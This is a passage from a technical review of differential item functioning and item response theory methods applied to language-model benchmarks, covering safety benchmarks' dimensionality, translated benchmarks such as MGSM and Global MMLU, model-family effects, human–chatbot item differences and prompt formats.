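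The robust test helped when abilities were skewed but the fitted model assumed a normal distribution. With mild skew, it was the only version that never flagged too many clean items. With strong skew, it sometimes flagged too few, while the usual test sometimes flagged too many and produced unusable statistics in up to 43% of the simulated datasets. However, the robust test loses some power. Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues found in *The Asymptotic Power of the Lagrange Multiplier Tests for Misspecified IRT Models* (2021) that the classical score test detected DIF more often in every condition they simulated. All of these are score tests without a lasso stage, so the results apply to the decorrelated score test only by analogy.

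### How well IRT fits language models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* contains some of the clearest evidence against a single ability. The researchers tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. For the 134 models with complete scores, they estimated one ability per benchmark and then looked for common factors behind these abilities.

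One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit badly. Its misfit index (RMSEA) was 0.32, and values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The first two were practically uncorrelated. Language models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

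A single dimension was also rejected when multidimensional models were fitted to the individual items. The log-likelihood for language models left out of the fit rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The researchers consider at least two dimensions certain and are less sure of the third. If an analyst pooled all eight benchmarks and tested for DIF assuming a single ability, a family of language models that refuses more readily could show DIF on hundreds of items even though none of the items is faulty.

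The one-ability assumption can fail even within a single task, not just across eight benchmarks with different aims. Luo and colleagues analyzed 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. In a 1PL or 2PL model with positive discriminations, the more able of two respondents is more likely to answer each item correctly, so no choice of difficulties can explain both records.

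A language model's leaning toward "Yes" or "No" works like a second trait here, so Luo and colleagues added a separate effect for each combination of language model, task and correct answer. Those effects left some structure unexplained. In a subset of 100 language models, letting models and items interact in two further dimensions reduced the average prediction error on held-out answers (the log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten splits of the data.

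The evidence on the shape of the curves better supports the 2PL model. On all eight safety benchmarks, likelihood ratio tests rejected equal discriminations, which varied about tenfold within each benchmark. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, favored a guessing floor only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge sometimes passes bad answers. BIC never favored a more complex model than the 2PL. But data from fewer than 200 respondents provide little information about the shape of a curve, and the TIMSS results show that models that fit equally well can lead to different conclusions about DIF.

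Even when the 2PL model has the right form, its discrimination estimates may be far off. The researchers split the language models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, the same items' discrimination was only 28% as high on AdvBench and 38% as high on HarmBench. Prior distributions that pull extreme values toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An overestimated discrimination distorts the DIF estimate in the same way as one fixed at the wrong value.

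### Why good predictions are not enough

IRT still predicts benchmark results well. On three of the safety benchmarks, language model rankings based on about ten adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. Hofmann and colleagues used ten items per benchmark to predict ranks on a second benchmark for the same capability. Their predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier selection method. Their multidimensional models did worse than a separate one-dimensional model for each benchmark.

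*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one dimension might suffice because language models all learn by predicting internet text, and this shared objective may dominate their performance across benchmarks. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the strong correlations between many capability benchmarks. But Hofmann and colleagues' comparison is weaker support than it seems, because with 102 language models, the extra parameters of a multidimensional model may add more noise than information even if a second dimension exists.

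Predicting a total score is much easier than describing every item correctly. Suppose an IRT model overstates the chance of success by ten percentage points on 125 items and understates it by ten on the other 125. Its predicted total is right, although it is wrong about every item. These errors don't cancel in a DIF test, because the test examines one item at a time and depends on how the error differs between groups.

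An item response model that is clearly worse at predicting individual answers can still rank language models almost as consistently. Zhou and colleagues fitted four-parameter models, which add a ceiling below 100% to the 3PL, to the answers of 12 language models. A neural network version predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for ordinary maximum likelihood. They also ranked the language models separately on two halves of the test data. The neural network version gave the same order on both halves, while with maximum likelihood one pair swapped places.

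A DIF test also becomes more sensitive to small errors as the sample grows. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would flag an item without DIF if misspecification created a false shift of a given size. The calculations assume that abilities are known and that the success rate is about 50%.

| False shift | 50 respondents per group | 250 per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
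| 0.1 logits | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.2 logits | 8% | 20% | 61% |
| 0.4 logits | 17% | 61% | 99% |
| 0.8 logits | 52% | 99% | 100% |

A shift of 0.2 logits changes a 50% chance of success by only five percentage points, which would hardly matter for predicting scores. With only 50 language models per group, the DIF test would usually miss a shift of this size, whether it came from a wrong item response model or from real DIF.

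### What an analyst can do about it

The simplest precaution is to compare groups of similar ability. A wrong discrimination, a guessing floor or an asymmetric curve produces false DIF because the model is fitted to different parts of the same curve in different groups, and this false DIF disappears if both groups have the same ability distribution. For English and Swahili, this would mean comparing strong language models in Swahili with somewhat weaker ones in English. The analyst would then lose the advantages of pairing, and the comparison still wouldn't protect against a second skill on which the groups differ.

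A richer item response model is another option, but it adds parameters when respondents are already scarce, which worsens the small-sample problems Jiang and colleagues warn about. On several of the safety benchmarks, the four-parameter model ended with a lower likelihood than the 3PL model, even though it contains the 3PL model as a special case. That can't happen at a true optimum, so the fitting had failed. Enriching the model for one flagged item at a time, as Huang and colleagues do, is more practical. They fix the exponent at several values, refit the item and see whether the DIF persists. If the DIF disappears at a high exponent and the problem really does have many steps, misspecification is a plausible explanation.

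Adding dimensions can remove false DIF, but it can also hide real DIF. Suppose one model family saw 30 benchmark items during training. Those items will tend to be easy for the same language models, and an extra dimension can represent this pattern as a skill the family is good at. The DIF then disappears from the results, even though the analyst wanted to find contamination. Dimensions that the analyst defines in advance, such as subject or correct answer, are safer than dimensions learned from the same responses. The decorrelated score test could in principle include them, since it works with any suitable likelihood, but each one adds nuisance parameters.

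Before interpreting any flag, the analyst can check for misfit by plotting each item's apparent DIF against its discrimination and difficulty. If steep items consistently look harder for the weaker group, as in the two-logit example, the cause is more likely to be the IRT model than dozens of separate item faults. The analyst can also test pairs of items for leftover dependence. *AI Cartography* (2026) does this for benchmark items using a score test. Its null hypothesis is that two items have no residual covariance after accounting for the latent abilities.

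Information matrix tests check the whole model by comparing the information matrix computed from second derivatives with the one computed from products of the scores. The two agree when the model is correct, so a clear difference suggests misspecification. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026) develops such tests for models that classify test takers by the skills they have mastered. For a penalized DIF model with thousands of parameters, an analyst would have to restrict the comparison to a few entries of the matrix, such as those for a flagged item. With only 100 language models as respondents, the test can miss a misfit large enough to produce false DIF, so passing it would be weak evidence that the item's curve is right.

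## Findings on translated benchmarks

Dhar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence so far of how often translated benchmark items show DIF. Using anchor items and the 1PL model, a simpler test than the decorrelated score test, they flagged 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU. Rates this high are a problem for any method that assumes most items are free of DIF, so it matters how much of them could be due to the study's design.

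### A third to a half of the tested items

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is a version of MMLU in 42 languages that mixes professional, crowdsourced and machine translation. Dhar and colleagues used 400 of its items from six subject areas, in seven languages, and all 250 MGSM items in eleven languages. They ran 103 language models on Global MMLU and 102 on MGSM, for a total of 568,900 scored answers. All the models were open and instruction-tuned, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

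They fitted the IRT models separately for each language, and on Global MMLU for each subject within a language. The DIF test then had three steps:

1. Rank the items by difficulty in every language, and take the quarter whose ranks vary least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, this gives 63 anchors and leaves 187 items to test.
2. Use the anchors to put each language's 1PL difficulties on the English scale, and subtract the English difficulty of every tested item.
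3. Divide this shift by a standard error from the Fisher information, and flag items with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 5%.

On MGSM, the flag rate ranged from 34% to 63%, with Swahili and Telugu tied at the top. The average shift, ignoring its sign and counting unflagged items too, was 1.14 logits. Swahili stands out even more on Global MMLU:

| Language, compared with English | Items flagged | Average shift (logits) |
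|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |
| Average | 31.8% | 1.50 |

Without Swahili, the average rate would be 24%. The flagged shifts are large across both benchmarks. When a model's ability matches an item's difficulty, they change the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points, from 50% to 12% or 88%.

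### Difficulty is more stable than discrimination

Dhar and colleagues also compared the item parameters between languages. Under the 2PL model, the rank correlation of MGSM difficulties between two languages averaged 0.48, but for discriminations it averaged only 0.10. For the guessing parameter of the 3PL model, the correlation was 0.35. The figures for Global MMLU were almost the same.

With about 100 models, a low correlation could be noise. To check this, the models were split into random halves, and each half was fitted separately within one language. The two sets of 2PL discriminations had an average correlation of 0.61. By the standard formula for split samples, two full-sized samples would then correlate at about 0.76 if discriminations were the same in both languages, so noise alone doesn't explain the correlation of 0.10 between languages. Both split-half figures are a little too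 high, because random halves probably put closely related models on both sides.

The Indo-European languages raised the overall agreement on difficulty, although a fair amount remains without them. Dhar and colleagues removed them to check for this, because European languages agree closely with one another. They found that Kendall's W rose slightly on MGSM under the 1PL model, from 0.544 to 0.560, and concluded that the agreement was not an artifact. But W depends on the number of languages, so the two values are not directly comparable. For unrelated rankings, W is about 0.09 with eleven languages and 0.20 with the remaining five. Converting W to an average correlation between pairs of languages gives a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM, and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU.

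### What could have moved the flag rate

Choosing anchors from the same data raises the DIF rate, because the study removes the most stable items before calculating it. If none of the anchors have DIF, about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items do.

Stable ranks also don't guarantee stable difficulties. Suppose every item's discrimination in Swahili is only 0.7 times its discrimination in English. The 1PL model fixes discrimination at 1, so it shrinks all the Swahili difficulties by the same factor, and no item changes rank. But an item two logits above the anchors' average in English is only 1.4 logits above it in Swahili, so it looks 0.6 logits too easy, while an item two logits below the average looks 0.6 logits too hard. The usual anchor correction under the 1PL model only subtracts an average shift, so these false shifts remain and raise the flag rate.

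Differences in discrimination between items have a similar effect when the models are weaker in one language, because items with high discrimination then look too hard in that language. This probably inflates the rate most for Swahili. But the test detects only shifts in difficulty, so it can miss items where only the discrimination has changed.

Ignoring the pairing of the answers lowers the flag rate. Ignoring lineages raises it, and so does error from the fitting method, which Fisher-information standard errors don't include. Dhar and colleagues fitted the 1PL model in two ways and found that the rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties averaged 0.93 but fell to 0.75 in the worst case.

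The net effect is unclear, and the robustness checks cover the item parameters and item selection, not the DIF test. Still, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the MGSM result. The fit of the 1PL model suggests a standard error of roughly 0.4 logits for the difference between two estimated difficulties. Without any DIF, the average shift would be about 0.3 logits, well below the observed 1.14. Either the items behave differently across languages, or the 1PL model misdescribes them differently in each language.

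Dhar and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to larger frontier models, or to benchmarks written in other languages rather than translated from English.

### What the decorrelated test would change

The model that Wang, Liu and Harring use would fit English and Swahili together, with a separate spread of ability for each language and a separate discrimination for each item. This would remove both sources of false shifts described above, apart from any remaining misfit. It would also test slopes for DIF, and it needs no anchors chosen in advance. Under the 1PL model, the lasso fixes the scale in a way that minimizes the total size of the DIF as the penalty goes to zero, so for the same difficulties the total would be no larger than with these anchors.

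However, there is little data to fit such a statistical model. For MGSM in English and Swahili, it would have 1,002 parameters, but 102 AI models answering in both languages give only 204 respondents, in related pairs. That is about five parameters per respondent, whereas the smallest simulation by Wang, Liu and Harring had almost five respondents per parameter. The standard errors would also have to account for the pairing and for shared lineages among the AI models, which the original test does not do.

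For shifts in difficulty, these flag rates are only just compatible with sparsity. The averages of 36% on MGSM and 24% on Global MMLU are below the 1PL model's limit of one half, but the adjusted shares for Swahili are about 47% and 52%. The MGSM average also exceeds the 2PL model's limit of one third for a twofold range of discriminations. A test with about 100 models will miss many smaller shifts, so the true share could be higher.

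Shifts in both directions would loosen these limits, but Dhar and colleagues report only the size of the shifts, not their direction.

Sparsity looks much less plausible for slopes. If discriminations barely correlate between languages, nearly every item has some non-uniform DIF, and a lasso that sets most slope differences to zero fits the wrong model. An analyst could leave all the slopes free and penalize only the difficulty shifts, but could then no longer single out items with unusual slopes and would need another constraint to fix the width of the scale.

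### Few translations are bad enough to stop a strong model

Peter and colleagues' repairs to MGSM show that only about 5–8% of its items had faults in the text serious enough to make a strong model fail. With the improved answer extraction, repairing the questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.6% to 100% in German, from 91.2% to 98.8% in French and from 94.4% to 99.2% in Swahili, or by 16, 19 and 12 items out of 250. The same repairs added five items in English, so some of these questions were ambiguous there too.

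Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar figure for AI agents in *OmnilingualGAIA2*. They machine-translated tasks such as managing email and calendars into ten languages. They then traced the causes of failures by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, and found that translation defects made 6.4% of the task–language pairs unsolvable. They attributed 55% of the performance gap between English and the other languages to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the automatic grading. Human annotators confirmed 91% of a sample of these attributions.

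When the model solved a task in English but failed every attempt in another language, a translation fault was the cause 59% of the time, compared with 12% when it failed only some attempts. A bad translation usually breaks the task on every attempt, while a model's weakness in the language tends to cause failures on only some of them.

Weaker models may fail on clumsy wording that a strong model can handle. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much ordinary translation errors reduce the performance of eight models. They took 651 machine-translated items from MMLU, GSM8K (the English source of MGSM) and ARC, a science test, and had four language models mark the errors. They used logistic regression to predict whether a model would solve the translated item, controlling for whether it had solved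 the English original and for flaws in the English text.

A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of 6 to 8 percentage points. The association may not be causal, and the automatic annotators often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. But if the size is about right, a typical error makes an item only about 0.3 logits harder, which a DIF test with 100 models would rarely detect. Translation errors therefore can't explain most of the flags, since ordinary errors are too mild and severe ones too rare. The average could include a few very damaging errors, but the MGSM repairs suggest that those are a small minority.

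Removing the estimated effect of translation errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models, because all of them lost a similar amount. Dhar and colleagues likewise found that item-level DIF need not change rankings much. They used the 1PL fit in one language to choose half of the MGSM items, then ranked new models by their accuracy on those items in another language. This ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the one from the full benchmark. An analyst who only wants to rank models can therefore tolerate much more DIF than one who wants to measure the gap between languages.

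Translation can make an item easier too. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), translating a question and its answer options separately can leak the answer in languages with grammatical gender, because the correct option may be the only one that agrees grammatically with the question.

Some faults are easy to find without statistics. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares the numbers that appear in nine translations of each problem. In one problem about vacant apartments, a model reading the Chinese version could not have reached the reference answer, and a reviewer judged that it had solved the problem it was given. But this check would not catch a missing "not", because the numbers would still match.

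The scoring script can produce DIF even when the translation is perfect. When the script read French number formats correctly, GPT-5's score on the original French questions rose from 80% to 90%. Without this fix, the 25 or so affected items would have looked much harder in French, although nothing was wrong with their text. A similar fault in the scripts that Dhar and colleagues used would increase the number of items they flagged.

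### Cultural content does not match the pattern

Cultural content is another plausible cause of DIF. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, mostly American or European. The share was 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). If cultural content caused most of the DIF, the humanities should have the highest flag rate.

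Dhar and colleagues found differential item functioning (DIF) in 23.5% of the humanities items, the lowest rate of the six subject areas, and in 45.1% of the STEM items, the highest. The low humanities rate makes sense for many items. A question about American law requires the same knowledge in Swahili as in English, so it shows DIF only if language models do worse on it in Swahili than their general weakness in the language would predict.

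The contrast between subjects may partly reflect statistical power. Answers to the humanities items were more predictable, which usually means that nearly all the models got an item right or nearly all got it wrong, so the difficulty estimates are less precise. Precision could also explain why science items had both more DIF and more stable difficulty ranks than other items. Noise makes ranks less stable and real shifts harder to detect, and the science estimates probably had less of it.

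### Separating language ability from cultural knowledge

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied cultural knowledge more directly. They gave 79 language models two sets of multiple-choice questions in English and in one of 13 other languages. The culture-agnostic set came from Global MMLU. The researchers took the culture-specific questions from benchmarks written in the local language, such as national exams, and translated them into English.

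They fitted a single 1PL model in which each item has the same difficulty in both languages, but each language model has a separate ability for every combination of question set and language. For language model $i$, the knowledge gap is

$$K_i=\big(\theta_{i,\text{specific},\text{local}}-\theta_{i,\text{specific},\text{English}}\big)-\big(\theta_{i,\text{agnostic},\text{local}}-\theta_{i,\text{agnostic},\text{English}}\big)$$

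The second bracket, which measures general proficiency in the local language, was negative for every main model in every language, averaging −0.79 logits. The first bracket varied in sign, but $K_i$ was positive in 98% of cases. In Chinese, for example, the average model was 0.44 logits worse than in English on the culture-agnostic questions and 0.48 logits better on the culture-specific ones, which gives a knowledge gap of 0.92 logits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often know more about a culture in its own language, but that weak general proficiency hides this advantage.

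The model assumes there is no DIF between languages, but Dhar and colleagues found it in at least a fifth of the tested Global MMLU items for every language. The result may still hold, because shifts in both directions would largely cancel over the 2,058 culture-agnostic questions. The knowledge gap can also be read as DIF in the same direction across a whole group of items. If an analyst gave each language model one ability per language and used the culture-agnostic questions as anchors, the Chinese versions of the cultural questions would be 0.92 logits too easy on average. A method that relies on sparsity would attribute the difference to whichever set of questions was smaller.

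Translation could account for part of the knowledge gap. Translation errors make the culture-agnostic questions, which were originally in English, harder in the local language, and the culture-specific questions, which were originally in the local language, harder in English. Both effects increase $K_i$. Native speakers checked the English translations of the culture-specific questions, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those with the highest rating, so the remaining risk is mainly in the culture-agnostic set. Thellmann and colleagues put the overall loss from translation errors at about 4 percentage points, or roughly 0.2 logits. That would explain only part of the average knowledge gap, which was around 0.7 to 0.95 logits, depending on how well resourced the language was.

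### Uneven training data

Translation also doesn't explain why the gap depends on where a model comes from, since all the models answer the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the knowledge gap in Chinese was 0.70 logits larger for six Chinese models than for the others. It was 0.60 logits larger in Arabic for two models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.30 logits larger in French for three French models. These groups are small and include closely related models, but the pattern is consistent with the models having seen more local text in training. Additional training in a language had less consistent effects. Two Greek models and a Polish one with such training had a larger knowledge gap than general models, while a Persian and an Arabic one had a slightly smaller gap.

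Training data can also favor English. Peter and colleagues warn that models may have memorized the English problems in MGSM, which come from GSM8K and have been public for years. Dhar and colleagues compare every language with English, so an item that many models memorized only in English would look too hard in all ten translations. Averaging the flag rate over the ten languages would then count one cause ten times, whereas a mistranslation should normally affect only one language.

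General weakness in reasoning is a less likely cause. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most errors on multilingual reasoning benchmarks come from faulty logic or calculation rather than from misreading the question. Such errors should also occur in English, making an item difficult in both languages without causing DIF. But that finding concerns frontier benchmarks, and the smaller models in the DIF study may misread Swahili or Telugu more often. A correctly translated but hard-to-parse sentence would then cause real DIF for those models and little or none for stronger ones.

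## Findings on model families and prompt formats

The evidence on model families comes from thousands of language models, compared with about a hundred for translated benchmarks. Differences between families on single items reappear among models from other developers, and they can change the order of closely ranked models. But these differences may simply reflect different strengths, and nobody has yet tested the individual items at a known error rate. Research on prompt formats, by contrast, covers thousands of formats but only a handful of models.

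### Removing general capability without family labels

Zheng and Yang used existing answers to five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning collection BBH, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The benchmarks have between 1,267 and 14,042 items. For language model $i$ from family $f(i)$ and item $j$, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\eta_{ij}+e_j+\delta_{j,f(i)}$$

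where $\eta_{ij}$ is the contribution of the model's capability, $e_j$ is the item's easiness and $\delta_{j,f(i)}$ is the family's extra advantage or disadvantage on the item. The capability term has several dimensions, so a family can be strong in history and weak in algebra without showing DIF on every history question.

Zheng and Yang learn these dimensions from the answers alone, using a singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. They choose the number of dimensions by how well it predicts held-out answers, and introduce the family labels only afterwards. They then hold $\eta_{ij}$ fixed and estimate the family effects with a ridge penalty, which charges for their squared size and so sets none of them to zero. The effects on each item sum to zero across families, so no family serves as the reference. An item's DIF is the distance between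 the families it favors most and least:

$$D_j=\max_f\delta_{jf}-\min_f\delta_{jf}$$

This measures only uniform DIF.

To test whether the family effects matter for rankings, Zheng and Yang split the models' owners (the accounts that uploaded them) into two halves. They used one half's models to choose items and scored the other half's models on those items, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. This way, no owner's models helped choose the items they were scored on. Within each group of items on the same subject and of similar easiness, Zheng and Yang kept the 50% with the smallest $D_j$, refining the choice over three rounds of purification. When scoring, they weighted the chosen items to preserve each group's share of the benchmark.

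Any shorter test will reorder some closely ranked models by chance. Zheng and Yang therefore compared the low-DIF items with 1,000 random subsets of the same length and composition.

### Close rankings change with the items

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's rank correlation between the full benchmark and the low-DIF items was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. The results were very different for near-tied pairs, which are models from different owners and families that score within one percentage point of each other. The last two columns of the table show how many more of these pairs swapped places under low-DIF scoring than under a typical random subset, for two ways of estimating capability.

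| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed, low-DIF items | Reversed, random items | Excess (points) | Excess with a logistic capability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

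On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did. About half the pairs would reverse if the low-DIF order were unrelated to the original one, so a one-point lead on MMLU-Pro barely predicts which model will lead on the low-DIF items. The excess also extends beyond tiny gaps. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed under low-DIF scoring and 4.5% under random scoring.

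The pattern held on those four benchmarks when Zheng and Yang left out any one model family, kept fewer models per owner, or removed models whose names suggested they were merged or distilled from others. It also held when the random subsets matched the low-DIF items in discrimination.

Family differences explain only part of the excess. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often under low-DIF scoring than under random scoring, so the low-DIF items must differ from the rest in some other way too. The excess was larger for pairs from different families, by 6.7 points on BBH, 9.3 on HellaSwag, 13.9 on MMLU and 18.0 on MMLU-Pro.

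Even these figures depend on how the analyst estimates capability. When Zheng and Yang replaced the decomposition with a multidimensional logistic model, the total excess on BBH and MMLU fell below the same-family excess they had found with the decomposition. They did not repeat the same-family comparison with the logistic model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining excess is specific to pairs from different families.

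### Family effects replicate, but nobody knows why

Zheng and Yang also estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners. Of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Of the items in the top fifth in both halves, 44% to 73% favored the same family most in each half. The agreement exceeded chance on every benchmark.

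WinoGrande's family effects replicated as well as those of the other benchmarks, but removing its high-DIF items caused no extra reversals. One possible reason is that WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so choosing half of them at random already reverses a third of the near-tied pairs. This makes a further effect harder to see.

Replication across owners rules out sampling noise, but it doesn't show that the effects replicate across lineages, because different owners' versions of the same base model may appear in both halves. The effects may therefore reflect a few influential base models rather than how a company generally builds its models.

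No family benefited consistently from low-DIF scoring. Gemma models gained 2.0 points on average on MMLU but lost 0.5 points on HellaSwag. Llama models lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande. Benchmarks in general are therefore unlikely to contain items that favor one company's models.

Zheng and Yang looked for a cause in the questions themselves by pairing 250 items that had high DIF in both halves with 250 similar items that did not. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labeled each question for ten features, such as factual knowledge, quantitative reasoning and negation, without being shown its DIF. No feature met the criteria for a difference between the two sets. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal reasoning, which was 9.6 percentage points less common in the high-DIF items according to one model's labels. The difference was only 0.8 points in the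 other model's labels.

The audit could have missed narrower features. It also could not detect causes that don't show in a question's text, such as the question being in Qwen's training data but not in Llama's.

Differences in the model families' strengths remain a plausible explanation for the family effects. Average family effects by subject or task had the same direction in both halves in 58 of 60 checks, as expected if families differ in broad skills that the capability term only partly captures. In half of the ten fits, prediction was best with the largest number of dimensions Zheng and Yang could try, so some differences in capability probably remain unaccounted for.

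They also tried to replace low-DIF items with other items that measured nearly the same mix of capabilities. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, such replacements existed for less than 0.3% of the scoring weight. Close matches are rare when the mix has up to 128 dimensions, but without them it is hard to tell whether rankings changed because of DIF or because the low-DIF items measure different skills.

### What item-level p-values would add

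Zheng and Yang's p-values apply to a benchmark's reversal rate or to the overall agreement between halves. For single items, Zheng and Yang provide an estimate of differential item functioning (DIF) and a ranking, but no threshold for separating real DIF from chance.

A large $D_j$ can easily arise by chance because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates. If each family had 50 independent models, and half of them solved an item with no DIF, the average $D_j$ with Zheng and Yang's penalty would still be about 0.6 logits. If 95% of the models solved the item, the average would be about 1.1 logits, because so few answers would be informative. Comparing items of similar easiness, as Zheng and Yang do, reduces this problem for rankings, but doesn't show how many of the high-ranked items have no DIF.

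The decorrelated score test would supply the missing p-values, either for one family's effect on an item or for all the families at once. It would also test whether families differ in slope, which $D_j$ can't detect. With five families, one as the reference, each item has eight focal parameters, and the 5% threshold for $T$ is 15.5. For a benchmark as long as MMLU, the analyst would also need to correct for multiple tests.

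Comparing model families is more promising than comparing languages because the family data include enough models. However, the statistical model of Wang, Liu and Harring assumes a single ability, which doesn't suit these data. Zheng and Yang's logistic version selected at least 16 dimensions on every benchmark. Some of these dimensions may represent lineages rather than skills, but a test that allows only one ability would probably flag many items merely because they draw on something a family is good at.

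The number of parameters is another obstacle. Even with one capability, the statistical model would have 12,678 parameters for WinoGrande and 140,428 for MMLU, while no benchmark has answers from more than 5,000 AI models. An analyst could instead treat the estimated capabilities as known and test each item in a separate logistic regression, which is closer to the problems Ning and Liu tried their method on. The resulting p-values would not account for error in the capability estimates.

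### Items that separate humans from chatbots

In 2023, Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggested using differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to check whether test items work equally well for humans and AI systems. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) did this for two exams in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*: a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions, taken by 931 high school students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each answered both exams 20 times, which gave 120 sets of answers per exam.

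Zeinfeld and colleagues matched humans and chatbots on the number of other questions they answered correctly. Using logistic regression, they found statistically significant and reasonably large differences between the two groups on 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. On one chemistry question about a series of dilutions, chatbots succeeded 92% of the time and students 43%. On another, which required interpreting diagrams of particles in a solution, chatbots succeeded 48% of the time and students 92%.

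The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions, including all 20 that logistic regression had flagged. But the two methods gave opposite results about which group each of those 20 questions favored. According to the Mantel–Haenszel results, students had the advantage on the dilution question. This can't be right, since students and chatbots had similar average scores in chemistry, 71% and 76%. The most likely explanation is a reversed label in the Mantel–Haenszel analysis.

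Zeinfeld and colleagues took the disagreement as a sign that one method might be unreliable, so they checked both with a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen humans 50 times and counted the questions each method still flagged. They concluded that the Mantel–Haenszel test was too noisy, but it flagged only about 3% of the questions on average, below the nominal 5%. Logistic regression flagged no entrance exam questions, but it flagged three of the chemistry questions in 16% to 22% of the runs. Success on those three questions was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such questions.

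A placebo test is a good idea for AI benchmarks too, but this one uses randomly chosen students, who are independent of one another. It therefore leaves out the most serious problem with the chatbot data, which is the dependence between the 20 runs of each chatbot. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.6 on a question after allowing for ability, the 120 runs carry about as much information as ten independent respondents. The largest differences would still be striking, but the p-values greatly overstate the evidence for a conclusion about chatbots in general.

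Two chemistry experts then read the flagged questions and concluded that chatbots had an advantage when a question required applying formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and were weaker at interpreting diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. This is a much clearer account than Zheng and Yang's audit produced. The difference between humans and chatbots may be easier to explain than the difference between Llama and Qwen. But the experts also knew which group each question favored, which makes it easy to find a reason, and they didn't compare the flagged questions with unflagged ones.

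### Thousands of prompts as groups

Prompt formats can produce DIF even when the questions and models stay the same. Suppose a multiple-choice problem has the options 3, 4, 1 and 2. If the prompt labels them A to D, the reply "C" is clear. If it labels them 1 to 4, the reply "3" could mean the third option or the value 3. Switching from letters to numbers makes this problem harder but has little effect on one whose options are city names.

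The dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* treats each prompt configuration as a group. It applies a method called PrismEval to answers that five open-weight language models gave under 6,005 configurations. The answers come from *DOVE* (2025), a dataset of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. Habba, Arviv and colleagues built it by varying features such as the wording of the instructions, the labels of the answer options and the characters that separate the options.

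Changing the prompt can affect the respondent as well as the item. A prompt that rules out written reasoning may make a language model worse at every problem, much as a model's general weakness in Swahili does, while the labels 1 to 4 make only certain problems harder. A simplified equation for model $i$, item $j$ and prompt configuration $g$ shows the two effects:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=(\theta_i+\gamma_{ig})-(b_j+u_{jg})$$

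The term $\gamma_{ig}$ is the change in the model's effective ability and $u_{jg}$ is the change in the item's difficulty. As with languages, the data can't distinguish a loss of ability in every model from an equal rise in every item's difficulty, so the analysis needs an assumption to fix the scale.

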